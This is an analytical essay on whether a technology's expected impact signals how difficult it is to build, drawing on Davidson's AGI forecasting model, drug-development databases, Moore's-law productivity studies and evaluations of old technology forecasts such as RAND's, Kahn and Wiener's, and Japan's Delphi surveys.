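| From ignorance of the strong nuclear force to the atomic bomb | 1930–1945 | 15 |
| How DNA, RNA and proteins are related | 1927–1957 | 30 |
| Most of today's classes of antibiotics | 1900–1962 | 62 |
| From before powered flight to the moon landing and jumbo jet | 1900–1969 | 69 |
| From the first general-purpose digital computer to 3 billion internet users | 1945–2015 | 70 |
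| The standard model of particle physics | 1895–1970 | 75 |
| Electrification of the US and Britain | 1880–1960 | 80 |
| From an early list of elements to the periodic table | 1789–1871 | 82 |
| Fast reading and editing of DNA | 1927–2020 | 93 |
| From the first solar panel to 2.6% of the world's electricity | 1881–2017 | 136 |
| From the first commercial steam engine to 80% of US power | 1712–1860 | 148 |

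Davidson uses the list to argue that ambitious research often succeeds within a century, and the list reasonably supports that claim. It is much less useful for comparing impact with difficulty, because all 11 advances were important and there are no minor ones to compare them with.

The periods for the solar panel, the steam engine, electrification and the internet also mostly measure how long the technology took to spread. The solar panel already existed at the start of its 136 years, as did the steam engine at the start of its 148. Without these four, the median of the remaining seven periods falls to 69 years and the mean to 61. The starting dates are debatable too. The atomic bomb took 15 years counting from 1930, but 49 counting from the discovery of radioactivity in 1896.

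Davidson warns that the examples are on the list because they succeeded, and that many failed research efforts are missing. In his conservative estimate of the first-trial probability, he divides by three to allow for these failures, which is the main reason that estimate is so much lower than his optimistic one. Dividing by three would be about right if two similar efforts had failed for every one that succeeded. In that case, the median completion time for all 33 efforts would be unknown, rather than 75 years, because more than half of them would never have finished.

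The supplement gives two reasons to think AGI resembles the successes: most experts believe it is feasible, and researchers would probably have given up if the goal were hopeless. Expert opinion has some force here. The argument from persistence is weaker, because people can pursue a valuable goal for a very long time without reaching it, as alchemists did when they tried to make gold.

### How major advances arrive

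In an essay based on its research into sudden jumps in progress, AI Impacts describes four patterns in the history of major technologies. One is that the first version is usually terrible. The first ship to cross the Atlantic under steam was slower than a fast sailing ship. The first transatlantic telegraph cable took a whole day to send a message as long as a couple of tweets, and it failed after three weeks.

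A comparison of impact and difficulty should use the same version of a technology for both. The Wrights spent four years developing their 1903 aeroplane, which had almost no practical use. Airliners that changed how people travel took decades more. A forecaster who compares the impact of the jumbo jet with the effort behind the Wrights' aeroplane will underestimate how much work that impact required. Impact and effort are both greater when measured at the later date, because engineers kept working on aeroplanes and people kept finding more uses for them.

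The atomic bomb is AI Impacts' clearest exception. The Manhattan Project needed a usable weapon quickly and had very little nuclear material, so its scientists solved many practical problems before their first test. AI Impacts thinks building a test device that was useless as a weapon would otherwise have been an easier first step. One commenter strongly disagreed, arguing that obtaining the nuclear material was the hardest part.

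Another pattern is rapid improvement after the first version. The brightest artificial light doubled in intensity about every ten years between 1800 and 1945, but every six months for more than 15 years after the invention of the laser in 1960. If this is typical, much of a technology's impact may come from relatively easy improvements after a difficult breakthrough. Bob Mumgaard, who runs Commonwealth Fusion Systems, says in CNN's *This company says nuclear fusion could finally power the grid and soon* that most impactful technologies go "from impossible to inevitable very quickly". Mumgaard has an interest in people believing this. His claim is also about speed rather than difficulty, and fusion had already taken decades of work by then.

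AI Impacts also finds that notable but less famous advances often come shortly before a major one, such as the bright electric lamps and explosive flashes that preceded the laser. This makes the total effort behind an invention hard to measure, because a historian has to decide how much of the earlier work to count.

Experts also tend to disagree about what will work until somebody succeeds. Few of the researchers racing to build a laser expected the winning design to work. Doubts and misunderstandings about penicillin delayed its development by about ten years, and its discoverer, Alexander Fleming, insisted that it was suitable only for surface infections. Before a major advance, even specialists often cannot tell from a technical description how much work is needed, so expected impact might still be a useful clue, contrary to the argument that such a description makes it uninformative.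 The specialists' disagreement does not show, however, whether a larger expected impact suggests more work or less.

AI Impacts had not rigorously checked the four patterns, and it put the chance that at least one was mostly wrong at about 50%. It had first noticed most of its examples as possible sudden jumps, so the sample leaves out many technologies that improved gradually.

### Ranking the cases by difficulty

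The cases rank very differently in difficulty depending on whether it is measured by time, money or missing prerequisites. Flight took about a century from Cayley's sketch, while the atomic bomb took less than seven years from the discovery of fission, so flight looks much harder by time. By money, the bomb looks harder, because it cost about two million times as much as the Wrights' aeroplane. The gap would still be enormous if the cost of flight included Langley's $70,000 and everything Lilienthal spent.

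Ranking the projects by how many prerequisites were missing changes the order again. In 1938 nobody had built a nuclear reactor, produced plutonium or separated uranium isotopes on an industrial scale. Concorde's designers started with far more experience, because military aircraft had been flying faster than sound since 1947. They still needed 13 years and more than £1 billion, largely because an airliner has to carry passengers safely day after day.

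Brooks prefers to judge difficulty by experience. In his 2018 IEEE Spectrum article, he calls electric cars and reusable rockets relatively easy because engineers already knew how to make most of the parts. He considers fusion very hard because nobody had shown that a power-producing reactor could work. Hyperloop, a proposed system of passenger capsules in nearly airless tubes, is hard because engineers would have to develop and combine a great many new parts, even though they may be able to build each one.

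This rule fits the cases better than impact does. Jenner and McLean adapted things that people already used, while the builders of the atomic bomb had to create whole industries. Concorde is a partial exception. Anyone could have applied the rule without knowing a technology's impact, which suggests that impact adds little once a forecaster knows what engineers have already done. But it is easy to find a rule that fits seven cases when their outcomes are already known.

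### Choosing cases after the fact

The seven cases were easy to find because they are famous. People remember Concorde because it was beautiful and cost two governments a great deal of money. They have forgotten thousands of duller failures, and leaving those out makes the difficulty of building a technology look more closely connected with large impact than it is.

A technology's realised impact can also differ from what a forecaster would have expected. Concorde's expected impact was high when engineers began work on it. In the 1960s airlines took options on more than 70 of the planes, and many people in the industry expected supersonic travel to become normal. Then fuel prices rose, and the United States banned civil supersonic flights over land because of the noise. By contrast, McLean turned to containers to save money on freight along the American coast, and hardly anyone foresaw what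 cheap shipping would do to world trade.

Sorting the same seven cases in different ways gives very different likelihood ratios. Each ratio is the first share in its row divided by the second.

| Way of sorting the cases | Hard ones with large impact | Easy ones with large impact | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realised impact, with fusion treated as large | 3 of 4 | 2 of 3 | 1.1 |
| Realised impact, with fusion treated as small because nobody uses it yet | 2 of 4 | 2 of 3 | 0.75 |
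| As in the top row, but with flight treated as easy because the Wrights spent so little | 2 of 3 | 3 of 4 | 0.9 |
| Expected impact, with Concorde treated as large and containers as small | 4 of 4 | 1 of 3 | 3 |

Expected impact is the right measure for testing the claim, and it gives the strongest support. But using the ratio of 3 in a forecast would be a mistake. The likelihood ratio depends on how common each of the four combinations is, and cases chosen to cover all four show only that each exists. Replacing the suitcase with penicillin, which was far more valuable and took more work but still much less than fusion, would cut the ratio to 1.5.

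## What data on research projects show

The main weakness of famous cases is that they leave out forgotten failures, but databases of drug projects include thousands of them. Researchers can match these databases to sales and patent records to check whether the projects with the largest payoffs failed more often.

A drug project starts in the laboratory. If it gets far enough, it goes through three phases of trials in people, from a few volunteers to large groups of patients. Most projects fail at some stage. A rough measure of difficulty is the number of projects, including failed ones, that companies start for each drug that reaches the market.

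### Sales and success by disease area

Pammolli, Magazzini and Riccaboni (2011), in *The productivity crisis in pharmaceutical R&D*, studied projects on more than 28,000 compounds since 1990. They found that companies were concentrating more of their research in areas with a high risk of failure, where patients lacked good treatments and nobody had yet exploited the biology. Riccaboni (2012), in *Is There a Productivity Crisis in Pharmaceutical R&D?*, gives the figures by disease area. The last column is calculated from the success rates.

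| Disease area | Projects | Average yearly sales per branded drug | Success rate | Projects per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer and immune system | 6,566 | $105 million | 1.8% | 56 |
| Infections | 4,737 | $82 million | 3.9% | 26 |
| Blood | 822 | $73 million | 3.8% | 26 |
| Heart and circulation | 2,139 | $46 million | 4.9% | 21 |
| Nervous system | 3,817 | $44 million | 2.9% | 35 |
| Muscles and bones | 1,472 | $23 million | 4.2% | 24 |
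| Urinary and reproductive system | 865 | $21 million | 11.8% | 9 |
| Digestion and metabolism | 2,046 | $15 million | 4.5% | 22 |
| Respiratory system | 1,165 | $13 million | 4.8% | 21 |
| Other | 945 | $11 million | 19.8% | 5 |
| Skin | 859 | $4 million | 6.6% | 15 |

Success rates are generally lower where sales are higher. The correlation between the 11 areas' rankings on the two measures is −0.76, where −1 would mean exactly opposite orders. In the five areas with average sales above $40 million, 3.0% of projects succeeded, compared with 7.5% in the other six.

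About 72% of the unsuccessful projects were in the five high-sales areas, compared with 50% of the successful ones. This gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.45 in favour of failure, based on far more than seven cases. A forecaster who learned that a project was in one of those areas should raise their estimate of its chance of failure from 95.7% to 97.0%. Excluding the mixed "other" category lowers the ratio to about 1.2.

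Even this modest link may exist partly because difficulty raises sales. Where most projects fail, the few drugs that succeed have little competition and can sell at high prices. Their average sales are therefore a poor guide to what people had expected a drug to be worth. Failure is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. Riccaboni notes that companies sometimes stop a project because a rival's drug has reached the market first, which doesn't mean that their own drug was hard to make.

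Cancer drugs rose from about 17% of projects in the 1990s to 23% in 2000–2007, while heart drugs fell from 11% to 6%. Riccaboni calculates that projects started in 2000–2004 would produce fewer than half as many new drugs per year as those started in the 1990s, and attributes most of the drop to this change in the mix of projects.

### Novel molecules

Krieger, Li and Papanikolaou (2022) provide a better test in *Missing Novelty in Drug Development*, because they estimate a drug's value before anyone knows whether it will work. They measured how much of its chemical structure each new candidate shared with the most similar earlier candidate that had reached human trials. A low score means the molecule is novel. Mevacor, the first approved drug in the statin family, which treats heart disease, scored 0.25. Zocor, which came four years later, scored 0.82 because it closely resembled Mevacor.

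Novel drug candidates failed more often. About 18% of candidates in the sample won approval from US regulators. A one-standard-deviation increase in novelty (0.21 on the similarity scale) lowered that chance by 4.4 percentage points, or about a quarter. This estimate comes from comparing drugs of similar age that the same firm developed for the same disease, so the differences between cancer and skin drugs can't explain it.

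The novel candidates also appeared to be worth more. Companies usually patent a molecule before they start serious development, and the stock market's reaction to the patent gives an estimate of how much investors expect the molecule to be worth, allowing for the chance of failure. The same increase in novelty raised this estimate by about 10%. Later patents cited the patents on novel candidates more often.

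Among approved drugs, novelty raised the estimated value by about 20%. A drug that is worth 20% more but is 24% less likely to succeed is worth about 9% less on average, so the higher value of the early patents must have some other source. Krieger and colleagues suggest that companies learn more from working on novel drugs, even when they fail. The estimate may also be imprecise, since it covers only 701 candidates. Novel drugs were harder mainly in that more of them failed early. The extra risk disappears by the last phase of trials, and novel drugs did not consistently need more trials or patients.

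The study shows that more novel molecules tend to be both riskier and more valuable, but it doesn't show that value is much of a clue to risk. Suppose a patent one standard deviation above average is worth 2.7 times as much as a typical one (an invented figure). Someone who learned that a drug's patent was that valuable should expect the molecule to be only about a tenth of a standard deviation more novel than average. Its chance of approval would fall from 18% to about 17.6%, a likelihood ratio of 1.03. A chemist who already knew how novel the molecule was would learn nothing about its risk from this link between value and novelty, though value could be linked to risk in other ways.

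### Newer results on novelty and failure

*The endless frontier?* (Pammolli, Righetto and colleagues, 2020) extended the earlier work to 50,150 projects, counting each pairing of a compound with a disease as a separate project. Companies were still concentrating on areas with high sales and low success rates. Part of this pattern may come from how the team measured success. They counted a project started as late as 2013 as unsuccessful if it had not reached the market by the end of their data, about four years later. Drugs often take more than ten years to reach the market, so a fast-growing area like cancer, which has many recent projects, can look harder than it is.

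Failure rates were lower at every stage for projects that entered a phase in 2010–2013 than in the previous decade, although the fall in the last phase of trials was too small to rule out chance. Cancer research improved significantly in the early stages, while drugs for the nervous system did worse in the last phase. Only one of 86 recent Alzheimer's projects won approval. Both areas have high potential rewards, so a forecaster could not have used the size of the reward to predict which would improve.

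The successful projects were more novel than the failed ones, contrary to what one might expect from Krieger and colleagues. Pammolli and colleagues measured novelty by how often a project's disease or biological mechanism had appeared in earlier projects. A typical successful project scored 0.083, which corresponds to about 11 earlier appearances, while a typical failed project scored 0.015, or about 66.

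The two results can both be true. A molecule with a new structure may act on a familiar mechanism, and a familiar molecule may treat a new disease. The newer measure is also biased, because when a disease is hard to treat, failed attempts accumulate and each new one looks less novel. Projects from the early 1990s had fewer predecessors and more time to reach the market, and the comparison does not adjust for this. Krieger and colleagues' comparison within the same disease and firm is more convincing on the narrower question of whether an unusual molecule is riskier.

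### How larger markets bring more drugs

Sales figures can't easily show how much extra research a valuable market attracts, because a good drug creates a large market for itself.

Acemoglu and Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, avoided the problem by using changes in the ages of Americans, which had nothing to do with chemistry. As the baby boomers grew older, the market for drugs that mostly young people take shrank, and the market for drugs that middle-aged people take grew. For every 1% increase in the potential market for a type of drug, about 4% more new non-generic drugs of that type arrived. The increase was 4–6% for drugs whose active ingredients were new to the United States.

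These effects look very large partly because the measure of potential market size reflects only changes in people's ages and incomes. Acemoglu and Linn estimate that when this measure rises by 1%, the actual market rises by about 4%, so the number of new drugs grew roughly in proportion to sales. They also warn that the extra drugs may be less useful than the earlier ones.

When a population ages, heart drugs become more valuable and more of them reach the market. Ageing doesn't make these drugs chemically harder to develop, so their rising value isn't a sign of rising difficulty.

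Later research on Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, is less consistent. Medicare began covering prescription drugs taken at home in 2006. Krieger and colleagues cite two earlier studies that found this led to more innovation in drugs for the elderly. In their own sample of 270 mostly large firms, however, greater demand for such drugs did not seem to increase development beyond the effect of the extra cash that firms expected.

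In Acemoglu and Linn's model, value can offset difficulty. Companies increase research on a type of drug until spending another dollar would only break even. In the simplest version, the number of new drugs per year equals the yearly profit from having the best drug divided by the average research cost of a discovery, minus the interest rate. The table uses invented costs and profits and an interest rate of 5%.

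| Research cost per discovery | Yearly profit from the best drug | Yearly research spending | Average time between new drugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $10 million | $5 million | 20 years |
| $100 million | $20 million | $15 million | 7 years |
| $200 million | $20 million | $10 million | 20 years |
| $200 million | $10 million | None | No new drugs |

If both the cost and the profit double, companies spend twice as much on research, so one new drug still arrives every 20 years. A historian who looked only at arrival dates would conclude that the two types of drug were equally hard to develop.

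### Projects that companies never start

The four rows of the table cover every combination of cost and profit once, so cost and profit are unrelated among them. But no company works on a drug that is both expensive to discover and not very profitable, so the last row never appears in a database of research projects. In the remaining three rows, cost and profit are related, because the less profitable drug is cheap to discover, while one of the two more profitable drugs is expensive.

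This is Berkson's paradox again, but here the missing cases are projects that never started rather than easy ideas that builders have already finished. Riccaboni's figures fit this well. In all four areas where fewer than 4% of projects succeeded, average sales were above $40 million. The figures don't show whether companies avoided difficult drugs with low expected sales or there were few such drugs to begin with.

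Universities and hospitals offer a partial check, because they have less need to make a profit. Pammolli and colleagues looked at drugs that non-commercial institutions both originated and developed from 2000 onwards. Those that reached the market earned about a twelfth as much as drugs that pharmaceutical companies handled throughout, and the projects were 5 to 28 percentage points less likely to pass each stage. The group with the less valuable drugs therefore failed more often, which is the opposite of the pattern across disease areas. Universities may simply be worse at running trials, but in that case failure rates reflect the developer's skill as well as the drug's difficulty.

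Companies also pass up some drugs that are both risky and valuable. Krieger and colleagues found that firms that expected more cash from the Medicare expansion started more drug projects, mainly on novel molecules. When R&D spending rose 1%, the number of novel candidates rose 1–1.6%, while the number of close copies of existing drugs rose no more than 0.3%. The firms also developed more novel drugs for children and young adults, so new demand from older patients can't fully explain the increase. Krieger and colleagues conclude that firms had been avoiding promising drugs because they feared running short of money if the drugs failed. If the data had included those drugs, the link between value and failure might have looked stronger.

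Whether this selection matters depends on the forecast. If companies are already working on a drug, a forecaster can use the pattern among past projects, whatever caused it. For an idea that nobody has decided to fund, the pattern could be badly misleading, because funders have not yet screened out the hard ideas of little value.

### Moore's law and the order of discovery

Research can also become harder because people make the easier advances first. Riccaboni gives this as one reason for the decline in the productivity of drug research. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) tested the idea in several industries by comparing the rate of improvement with the number of researchers working on it.

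Their best-known example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. In the 2017 version of the paper, Bloom and colleagues divided chip companies' research spending by the wages of highly skilled workers to estimate how many researchers it could pay for. That number rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while chips kept improving by about 35% a year. Each doubling therefore took about 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971. The most cautious of their main estimates puts the increase at 8-fold. Counting only Intel puts it at 347-fold, but Intel started from a very small base in 1971.

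Farm research shows a similar but less regular trend. Between 1969 and 2009, yield improvement per researcher fell 52-fold for corn and about 4-fold for cotton, counting only research on better seeds. If research on crop protection is also counted, it fell 12-fold for corn and rose for cotton.

"Harder" here means that the same percentage improvement takes more work. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that a more accurate title would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. Doubling every two years multiplied the number of transistors on a chip by about 3 million between 1971 and 2014, so a doubling in 2014 added about 3 million times as many transistors as one in 1971. Measured by transistors added, each researcher achieved far more in 2014 than in 1971.

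Doubling chip density has become harder over time, which is good evidence that later advances in a field tend to be harder than earlier ones. But each doubling is the same size in percentage terms, so the comparison doesn't show whether larger advances are harder than smaller ones. It gives a forecaster a reason to expect unbuilt technologies to take more work than similar existing ones, whether their impact is large or small.

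Bloom and colleagues suggest one way that impact might matter. Computer chips are useful almost everywhere, so they attracted a huge expansion of research, which may have used up the easier ideas faster. A very valuable field could then have unusually hard problems left, although someone who knew how much research it had already received would learn nothing more about their difficulty from the field's value. The calculation of research productivity also exaggerates this effect somewhat, because if companies hire twice as many researchers and some of them duplicate each other's work, measured productivity falls even if ideas are no harder to find.

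*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) disputes the broader conclusion. It found that US firms were getting more patents for a given amount of research, and that firms whose patents grew faster still had faster growth in output per worker. The growth that patents didn't account for had declined. The 2025 version of the paper also found little evidence of a general decline in high-quality patents, which counts against the possibility that companies were filing more patents on smaller ideas.

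If Fort and colleagues are right, slow economic growth is weak evidence that discoveries have become harder. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests that discoveries may instead have become harder to sell. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* points out that a large supply of artificial researchers would help much less if the main obstacles lay outside research.

The dispute most weakens Bloom and colleagues' estimate that research productivity across the whole US economy fell 41-fold after the 1930s. The evidence from chips is more secure because it relies on a count of transistors rather than on what customers did with them. Clancy's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* also stresses that many different fields need more research for each improvement than they used to.

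### Extending the pattern to larger technologies

The drugs in these studies differ far less in value than the technologies that forecasters argue about. Average sales in Riccaboni's table range from $4.4 million to $105 million, a 24-fold difference. A trend line through the 11 areas suggests that drugs with ten times the sales take about 2.6 times as many projects per success, or twice as many without the "other" category.

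If the same trend continued, a technology worth a thousand times as much would take 8 to 18 times as many projects. That would be a large effect, but the estimate extends the trend more than a hundred times beyond the range of the data, and a small change in the trend's slope doubles the estimate.

The reasons for the trend may not apply outside drug development either. A drug's sales depend heavily on how many people are ill and what they or their insurers will pay, and neither makes the molecule harder to find. The Gradient argued, in discussing AI, that a technology must handle many different tasks to transform an economy. Drug data can't test that idea, because a drug can earn a great deal by doing one thing well.

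## What old technology forecasts show

Old forecasts cover technologies from new fabrics to undersea colonies, a much wider range than drug databases cover. They are also a fairer test than remembered successes. Someone who listed 100 future inventions in 1967 couldn't know which would fail, so the failures are still on the list, and a reader today can work out what share came true. If the forecaster also rated how important each invention would be, the reader can check whether those expected to be more important failed more often.

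People rarely check old forecasts against what happened. *How accurate are your forecasts* (2009) gives several reasons. Forecasts often belong to paying clients and stay private, changing conditions make them obsolete, and clients act on a forecast around the time they receive it, so nobody gains much from checking it decades later. Futurists who score their own work can report good results. The futurist Hines reports an accuracy of about 67% for one set of forecasts made with colleagues, and adds that the inventor Ray Kurzweil claimed to be exactly right 78% of the time.

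### The RAND survey

*Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) describes forecasts that experts made for RAND, a research organisation founded to assist the US Air Force. Gordon and Helmer used RAND's Delphi method, in which experts answer a questionnaire separately, see an anonymous summary of everyone's answers, and can then revise their own.

Some of the answers were badly wrong. *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, a later RAND article by Bauman, describes a panelist who expected people to control gravity and use it to lift enemy troops off the ground. Gordon and Helmer were surprised that the other experts didn't reject this outright. The panel also underestimated population growth, expecting 8 billion people by 2100, a number the world reached in 2022. A few striking examples aren't enough to calculate a success rate, let alone separate rates for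 important and minor developments.

The wording of the question is also a problem. According to the National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010), the organisers asked for breakthroughs that were both urgently needed and feasible within 50 years. An expert who thought a breakthrough was important but not feasible in that time had no reason to list it, so the cases that would best support the claim that high impact is evidence of difficulty are missing.

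The wording could also produce Berkson's paradox. If an expert listed doubtful ideas only when the need was urgent, the urgent ideas on the list would look harder on average, even if urgency and difficulty were unrelated among all the ideas the expert had considered.

### One hundred innovations for the year 2000

In their 1967 book *The Year 2000*, the military strategist Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts rate each forecast from 1 to 5. Scores of 1 and 2 meant a remarkable or a good prediction that had come true, 3 meant one that hadn't come true yet, and 4 and 5 meant one that was wrong or absurd. About 45% of the forecasts had an average score of 2 or lower, which counted as accurate, according to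 Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*.

The best-rated forecasts were cheap worldwide communication, widespread use of computers in business, satellite broadcasts to homes, and many uses for lasers. The worst-rated were two forecasts of human hibernation, nuclear explosives for mining, and cheap missile defence. The size of the expected effect doesn't distinguish the two groups, since cheap missile defence would have changed the balance between nuclear powers. The field of technology seems to have mattered more. The economist John Kay finds the list too hopeful about materials, transport, medicines and daily life, and thinks electronics was the only area where extending past trends would have predicted too little progress. Kay also points out that automated grocery stores were feasible but people didn't want them, so difficulty doesn't explain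 that failed forecast.

Kahn and Wiener were probably very overconfident. They said they would agree with about 90–95% of the estimates behind their list of 100 innovations. They gave a second list of 25 "less likely but important possibilities" odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1 (about 17% to 83%), so Muehlhauser infers that each item on the first list must have seemed more than 83% likely to them. Lowering every probability would have improved their forecasts. Lowering only the probabilities of high-impact items would have been better only if those items did worse than the rest. This is hard to check because Kahn and Wiener did not rate the 100 innovations by impact, and anyone rating them today knows that computers changed the world and hibernation came to nothing.

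Combining the two lists would also make the important items look less likely, because only the unlikely ideas had to be important to be worth mentioning.

Davidson's model would give a 45% success rate over 33 years if work on every item had started in 1967 and the first-trial probability were about 1 in 41. That probability is higher than Davidson's optimistic figure of 1 in 50. But Kahn and Wiener picked these items because they looked likely, and some, like the laser, already existed.

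The 45% also depends on how the judges handled vague wording. They disagreed most about ambiguous forecasts, such as one predicting new techniques for keeping fit. Averaging their scores hides some of this disagreement. If four judges gave a forecast a 1 and the other four gave it a 3, it would count as accurate, although half the judges thought it hadn't happened.

### Japan's national surveys

Japan's government has surveyed experts about the next 30 years of technology roughly every five years since 1971. Each survey contains hundreds of "topics", or short descriptions of possible developments. By the fifth survey, the list had grown to 1,149 topics, and 2,385 experts completed the final round, according to *The 5th Technology Forecast Survey*, a summary from NISTEP, the government institute that took over the work. The experts rated each topic's importance and estimated when it would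 happen, which makes these surveys much more useful than Kahn and Wiener's list for testing the claim about impact.

The Institute for Future Engineering's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011) gives the results of checks made about 20 years after each of the first five surveys. The last column is the sum of the two before it.

| Survey | Not realised | Fully realised | Partly realised | Fully or partly |
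|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 36% | 28% | 36% | 64% |
| 1977 | 16% | 21% | 63% | 84% |
| 1982 | 29% | 20% | 51% | 71% |
| 1987 | 29% | 16% | 55% | 71% |
| 1992 | 32% | 10% | 58% | 68% |

The 1971 survey has the best record if only full successes count and the worst if partial ones count too. Counting partial successes raises the 1992 survey's success rate from 10% to 68%. How good experts seem at forecasting technology therefore depends mostly on whether partial successes count.

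*Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* (Yokoo, 2011) explains that a topic was partly realised if some of its contents existed, or if it had come true from some points of view. Panels decided this by discussion, according to the Japanese original (Yokoo, 2010). In 2009 they judged artificial intelligence that mimics the brain's thought processes and tourist trips around the Earth by spaceship to be partly realised. Such generous scoring could hide a link between impact and difficulty, because an ambitious topic has more parts, and achieving any of them earns some credit.

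The Institute for Future Engineering's *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2023) later checked 1,596 topics from the fifth, sixth and seventh surveys and found that about 70% had come true at least in part. Researchers searched for press releases and news reports, sent unclear cases to a network of experts, and then consulted people with forecasting experience. The result is more impressive because the sample included 147 topics from the fifth survey that an earlier check had found unrealised. But the rules gave partial credit to topics with unclear definitions if they had come true to some extent, so vague wording could raise the score.

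### Success by rated importance

The published summaries of these checks don't give separate success rates for topics of high and low importance. Yokoo remarks that topics the experts considered less important were generally realised less often, with some exceptions in information technology, but gives no percentages. A good place to look for them is the institute's longer report by Kuroki and Yokoo (2023), *Evaluation of long-term perspectives on S&T*.

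Yokoo's remark that the important topics succeeded more often is weaker evidence against the claim about impact than it first appears, because the pattern could exist even if those topics were harder to build. A development that few people want attracts little work, and Yokoo found that topics which failed for lack of demand tended to have low importance ratings from the start.

The ratings may also be biased. The same experts judged importance and timing on the same form, and someone who expects a technology soon may rate it as more important because its uses are easier to imagine. If experts rate whatever they already think likely as important, then topics rated important will succeed more often whether or not impact is related to difficulty.

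Importance also differs somewhat from impact. In the fifth survey, 35 of the 43 topics with "high" ratings for importance concerned a healthy and stable life, including environmental protection, curing disease and preventing disasters. A reliable warning before an earthquake, for example, would be extremely important in Japan but would not change how most people work.

Some hard problems appear in several of the surveys. In 1977, experts expected a practical way to stop cancer from spreading by 1993. In 1982 they expected it by 1999 or 2003, depending on their field, and in 1992 by 2007 or 2011. It still did not exist in 2009. Organisers keep asking about important unsolved problems and drop the solved ones, so combining the surveys would overcount important failures. As in the selection argument, this would make important topics look harder than they were.

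NISTEP's records could support a much better test. A researcher could count each repeated topic once, then compare high- and low-importance topics in the same field that experts had expected to arrive in the same year. The comparison should separate failures by the causes the panels recorded, which were technical problems, social problems, cost, better alternatives and low demand. The invented figures below show why this matters.

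| Rated importance | Topics | Built | Failed for technical reasons | Failed for other reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 100 | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| Low | 100 | 50 | 20 | 30 |

The important topics succeed more often here, by 60% to 50%. But if we exclude topics that failed for other reasons, technical problems stopped 33% of the important topics and 29% of the others. (This comparison is imperfect, since some of the unwanted topics might have proved hard if anyone had tried.) Importance would then be slight evidence of difficulty, and since the experts had expected both groups at the same time, they would have missed that evidence in their technical estimates. If the gap disappeared, that would support the opponents' view that expected impact adds no information about difficulty once you have a good technical estimate.

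It can be hard to decide why a forecast failed. About 30% of the unrealised communications topics in the fourth and fifth surveys failed because an alternative arrived. For example, experts expected a worldwide network based on ISDN, a system for sending data over telephone lines, by 2004. The internet made that network unnecessary, and the expected impact arrived without it.

Newer surveys should make the test easier. In NISTEP's *The 9th Science and Technology Foresight* (2010), experts gave one date for when a technology would first work somewhere in the world and another for when people in Japan would be able to use it. They expected drugs that prevent cancer from spreading to exist by 2023 but not to reach general use until 2032. Scoring the first date separately would avoid mistaking slow adoption for technical difficulty.

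### Experts who said "impossible"

Organisers rarely include technologies that experts consider impossible, so these lists contain few cases of experts wrongly dismissing a technology. The science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke collected some in "Hazards of Prophecy", part of his 1962 book *Profiles of the Future*. He distinguished two kinds. In a "failure of nerve", experts have the facts they need but refuse to accept what those facts imply. In a "failure of imagination", a crucial fact is still undiscovered, and the experts don't allow for it.

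Shortly before the Wright brothers flew, the astronomer Simon Newcomb argued that no combination of known materials, machines and forces could produce a practical flying machine. In 1941 another astronomer, J. W. Campbell, calculated that a rocket would have to weigh a million tons at take-off to carry one pound to the moon and back. Arthur C. Clarke considered these failures of nerve. He considered Rutherford's dismissal of atomic power a failure of imagination, because nobody had discovered fission yet.

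These experts gave physical reasons, and their mistakes were about physics and engineering. Like the early doubts about lasers and penicillin, those mistakes show that specialists can misjudge a technical task, but not that anyone went wrong by treating a large impact as a reason for doubt. If the experts had also counted a large expected impact against the technology, these particular forecasts would have been even worse.

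Clarke chose dismissals that turned out to be wrong, so his examples don't show how often experts are mistaken when they call something impossible. Experts have also correctly dismissed many perpetual motion machines. Measuring how often they are wrong would require a list of dismissals compiled before the outcomes were known.

The Japanese surveys offer a weaker version of such a list, because they include topics that experts expected only in the distant future. When panels checked each survey about 20 years later, 20–30% of the topics that were not yet due had already come true at least in part. In the life sciences, this was true of 29 of the 46 topics that experts in 1992 had expected after 2010. In energy and in space, only one or two topics arrived early. A rule that distant goals are easier than they look would therefore have worked in the life sciences but not in energy or space.

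Lenient scoring affects these results as well. Thirteen topics from the 1992 survey were counted as coming true more than five years early, but all 13 were only partly realised. Cloning livestock from adult cells is a clearer case of early arrival. Experts were predicting it for 2015 just before scientists announced in February 1997 that they had cloned Dolly the sheep this way. Yokoo partly blames the Delphi method, which reports the middle of the experts' answers and can hide a minority who expect a breakthrough.

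### The test that Davidson proposed

Davidson suggested testing the AGI model on a list of things that people in 1920 thought would be "big deals" in the 20th century, mainly to see whether the model's probabilities would have matched what happened, but did not carry out the test. If a serious research field had worked on each item from 1920 to 2000, the model predicts that about 21% of the items would exist by 2000 at a first-trial probability of 1 in 300, and about 45% at 1 in 100. A list of 100 items should be long enough to distinguish between the two probabilities if the items are reasonably independent.

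Davidson also suggested collecting predictions from 1850–1920 that seemed highly ambitious or crazy at the time, and counting how many came true. This test selects technologies that people already doubted, so if most of them failed, the doubters might have been good judges of engineering. The 1920 list is better for studying impact, as long as its compilers choose items by their expected effects without considering how likely they seemed.

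Neither test includes a comparison group. If 30% of the technologies expected in 1920 to have a large impact had succeeded, we could infer little about the effect of impact without also knowing how often the period's modest predictions came true. A researcher could take both kinds of prediction from the same magazines and record how many people were working on each. Turchin's *It's tough to make predictions, especially about the future* describes a collection of *Popular Mechanics* predictions from 1902 to 1969 that could help. The collection is titled *The Future That Never Was*, so its editors may have preferred entertaining failures, and the original issues would be a safer source.

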